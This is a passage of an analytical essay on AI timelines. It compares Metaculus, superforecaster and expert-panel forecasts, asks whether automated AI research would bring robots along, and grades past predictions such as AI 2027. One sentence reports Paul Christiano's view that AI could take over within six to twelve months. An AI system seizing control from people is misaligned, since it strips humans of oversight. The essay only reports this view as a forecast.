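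The choice of forecasters explains part of this. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) considered criteria much like those for general AI, but with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the robot task of the model car. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports their median as 2060. The Metaculus median was 2040 on the day the tournament closed, although its question included the robot task. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the two definitions as the same, but the superforecasters had the easier target and still gave the later date. The 80,000 Hours article also suggests that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

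A stricter standard can also push the forecast date back. The panel's AGI has to beat most professionals in every office job, whereas the Metaculus systems have to pass a few tests. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition of general AI too demanding about robots but too lax about everything else, since a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for passing the tests. When they were later asked about AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, they gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. Replacing all labour includes physical work, so the need for robots may explain some of the difference.

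Comparing the two Metaculus questions gives the best indication of how much the robot requirement matters, because the same community forecasts both. Their medians are now three years and two months apart. That gap isn't due to the robot requirement alone, since the general AI question also requires passing the harder Turing test.

The gap between the two forecasts has shrunk by about half. In October 2022, according to Hadshar, the medians were 2028 without a robot and 2040 with one. Three years later, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) listed them as October 2027 and June 2033. The forecast with a robot is now about seven years earlier, while the one without has barely moved. Forecasters may have become more hopeful about robots, about hard Turing tests, or that a developer's claim would settle the question.

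Other surveys mix robots and software, which makes their answers hard to interpret. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticised a question that offered three scenarios for 2030. Even in the slowest, household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so no scenario matched the view of an expert who expected excellent software but no such robots. One of the researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the best match. The institute did correct a related error. It had presented the share of panelists expected to choose each scenario as the probability of that scenario.

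### Whether automated research would bring robots along

The most serious argument for early physical parity is that AI could take over AI research. Automated researchers could then improve every kind of model, including those that control robots, and the resulting robots could help run experiments and build more robots. In that case, today's pace in robotics would be a poor guide, because it reflects what human researchers can do.

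As evidence for the first step, Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment that AI already makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's range for the overall acceleration, 1.3 to 3, would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.5. The 2027 date therefore relies on an uncertain estimate for a single company.

In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that smarter general models may make robots less brittle without anyone working specifically on robotics. He points to Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, but it mainly showed faster programming, and Claude still couldn't push a ball back reliably.

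How much automated research could help depends on which part of the remaining work it speeds up. Suppose robotics would need another 20 years at today's pace, and AI makes all of the research ten times as fast except for physical trials and construction. The wait falls to six and a half years if trials and construction account for a quarter of the 20 years, but only to fifteen and a half if they account for three quarters. People who expect fast progress have to argue that simulation and better learning methods can replace most of the trials, which hasn't yet happened for handling objects.

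In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could sustain itself without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. He has written about driverless cars and delivery robots, and says such technologies always take longer than people expect because work in the physical world needs capital and runs into many practical barriers.

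One reply to Lee is that human researchers developed all the technologies he has in mind, so their record can't show what automated researchers would achieve. This is a fair objection to his outside view, but self-sufficient AI would still need robots to be manufactured in large numbers. HLMI doesn't need large numbers of robots, so part of Lee's delay doesn't apply to it.

Others doubt the first step. Naam points to the gap he found between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI and Google. Wiblin adds that coding is only one part of AI research, and that the messier parts could lag many years behind it. To show how quickly an exponential can become absurd, he also notes that if Anthropic's revenue had kept growing as it did in early 2026, it would have equalled the world's current output in early 2028.

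A reply to both is that AI can speed up research without doing every part of it, and METR estimates that it already does. It is unclear how far the acceleration will go. Zvi thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is possible but less likely than not, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot. He reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants development to pause.

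The dispute about robots can be expressed as a disagreement over the chance of physical parity if mental parity arrives. Starting from the earlier 60% chance of mental parity by 2040, someone who expects automated research to solve robotics might put that chance at 80%, which gives a 48% chance of both. Someone who shares Lee's doubts might put it at 15%, which gives 9%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how people who agree about software can still differ fivefold on the chance of human-level AI if the definition includes physical work. If it covers only mental work, both would say 60%.

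### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, newer data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%. At those rates, what the scenario covers in a year takes 16 to 18 months. They were grading their own project's forecast, but its predictions were specific enough to be wrong, and they found a moderate delay rather than a failure.

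The forecasters' dates have been less stable than their predictions about pace. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that until April 2026, Lifland's median for AI that could replace human programmers was early 2032. By November he expected AI that could replace researchers, a harder target, in 2027. New evidence can justify a large revision, but a forecast that moves by more than four years within a year should have a wide margin of error.

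Some of the boldest predictions can soon be checked. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Anthropic expected AI in late 2026 or early 2027 to have the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields and to be able to interface with the physical world. The prediction about the physical world is so vague that controlling a robot dog might satisfy it.

The slower forecasters have a poor record on benchmarks. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly the level forecast for December, with more than seven months left in the year. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the 2022 superforecasters' predictions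 about training compute have also proved wrong.

These errors don't show that the panel's date of 2050 for AGI is too late. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before AGI. If benchmarks leave out most of what makes office work difficult, the panel could still be right about AGI despite misjudging the benchmarks.

For machines in the physical world, the slower forecasters have done better, as the missed dates for driverless cars and laundry-folding robots show. Nobody has scored both sides on the same questions, so these examples can't give an exact correction, but they suggest that a forecaster shouldn't apply one side's record to everything. For software, *AI 2027*'s later score of 75% would turn a predicted wait of three years into four, but that score can't be used to estimate how long a robot will need to learn to hang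 up a shirt.
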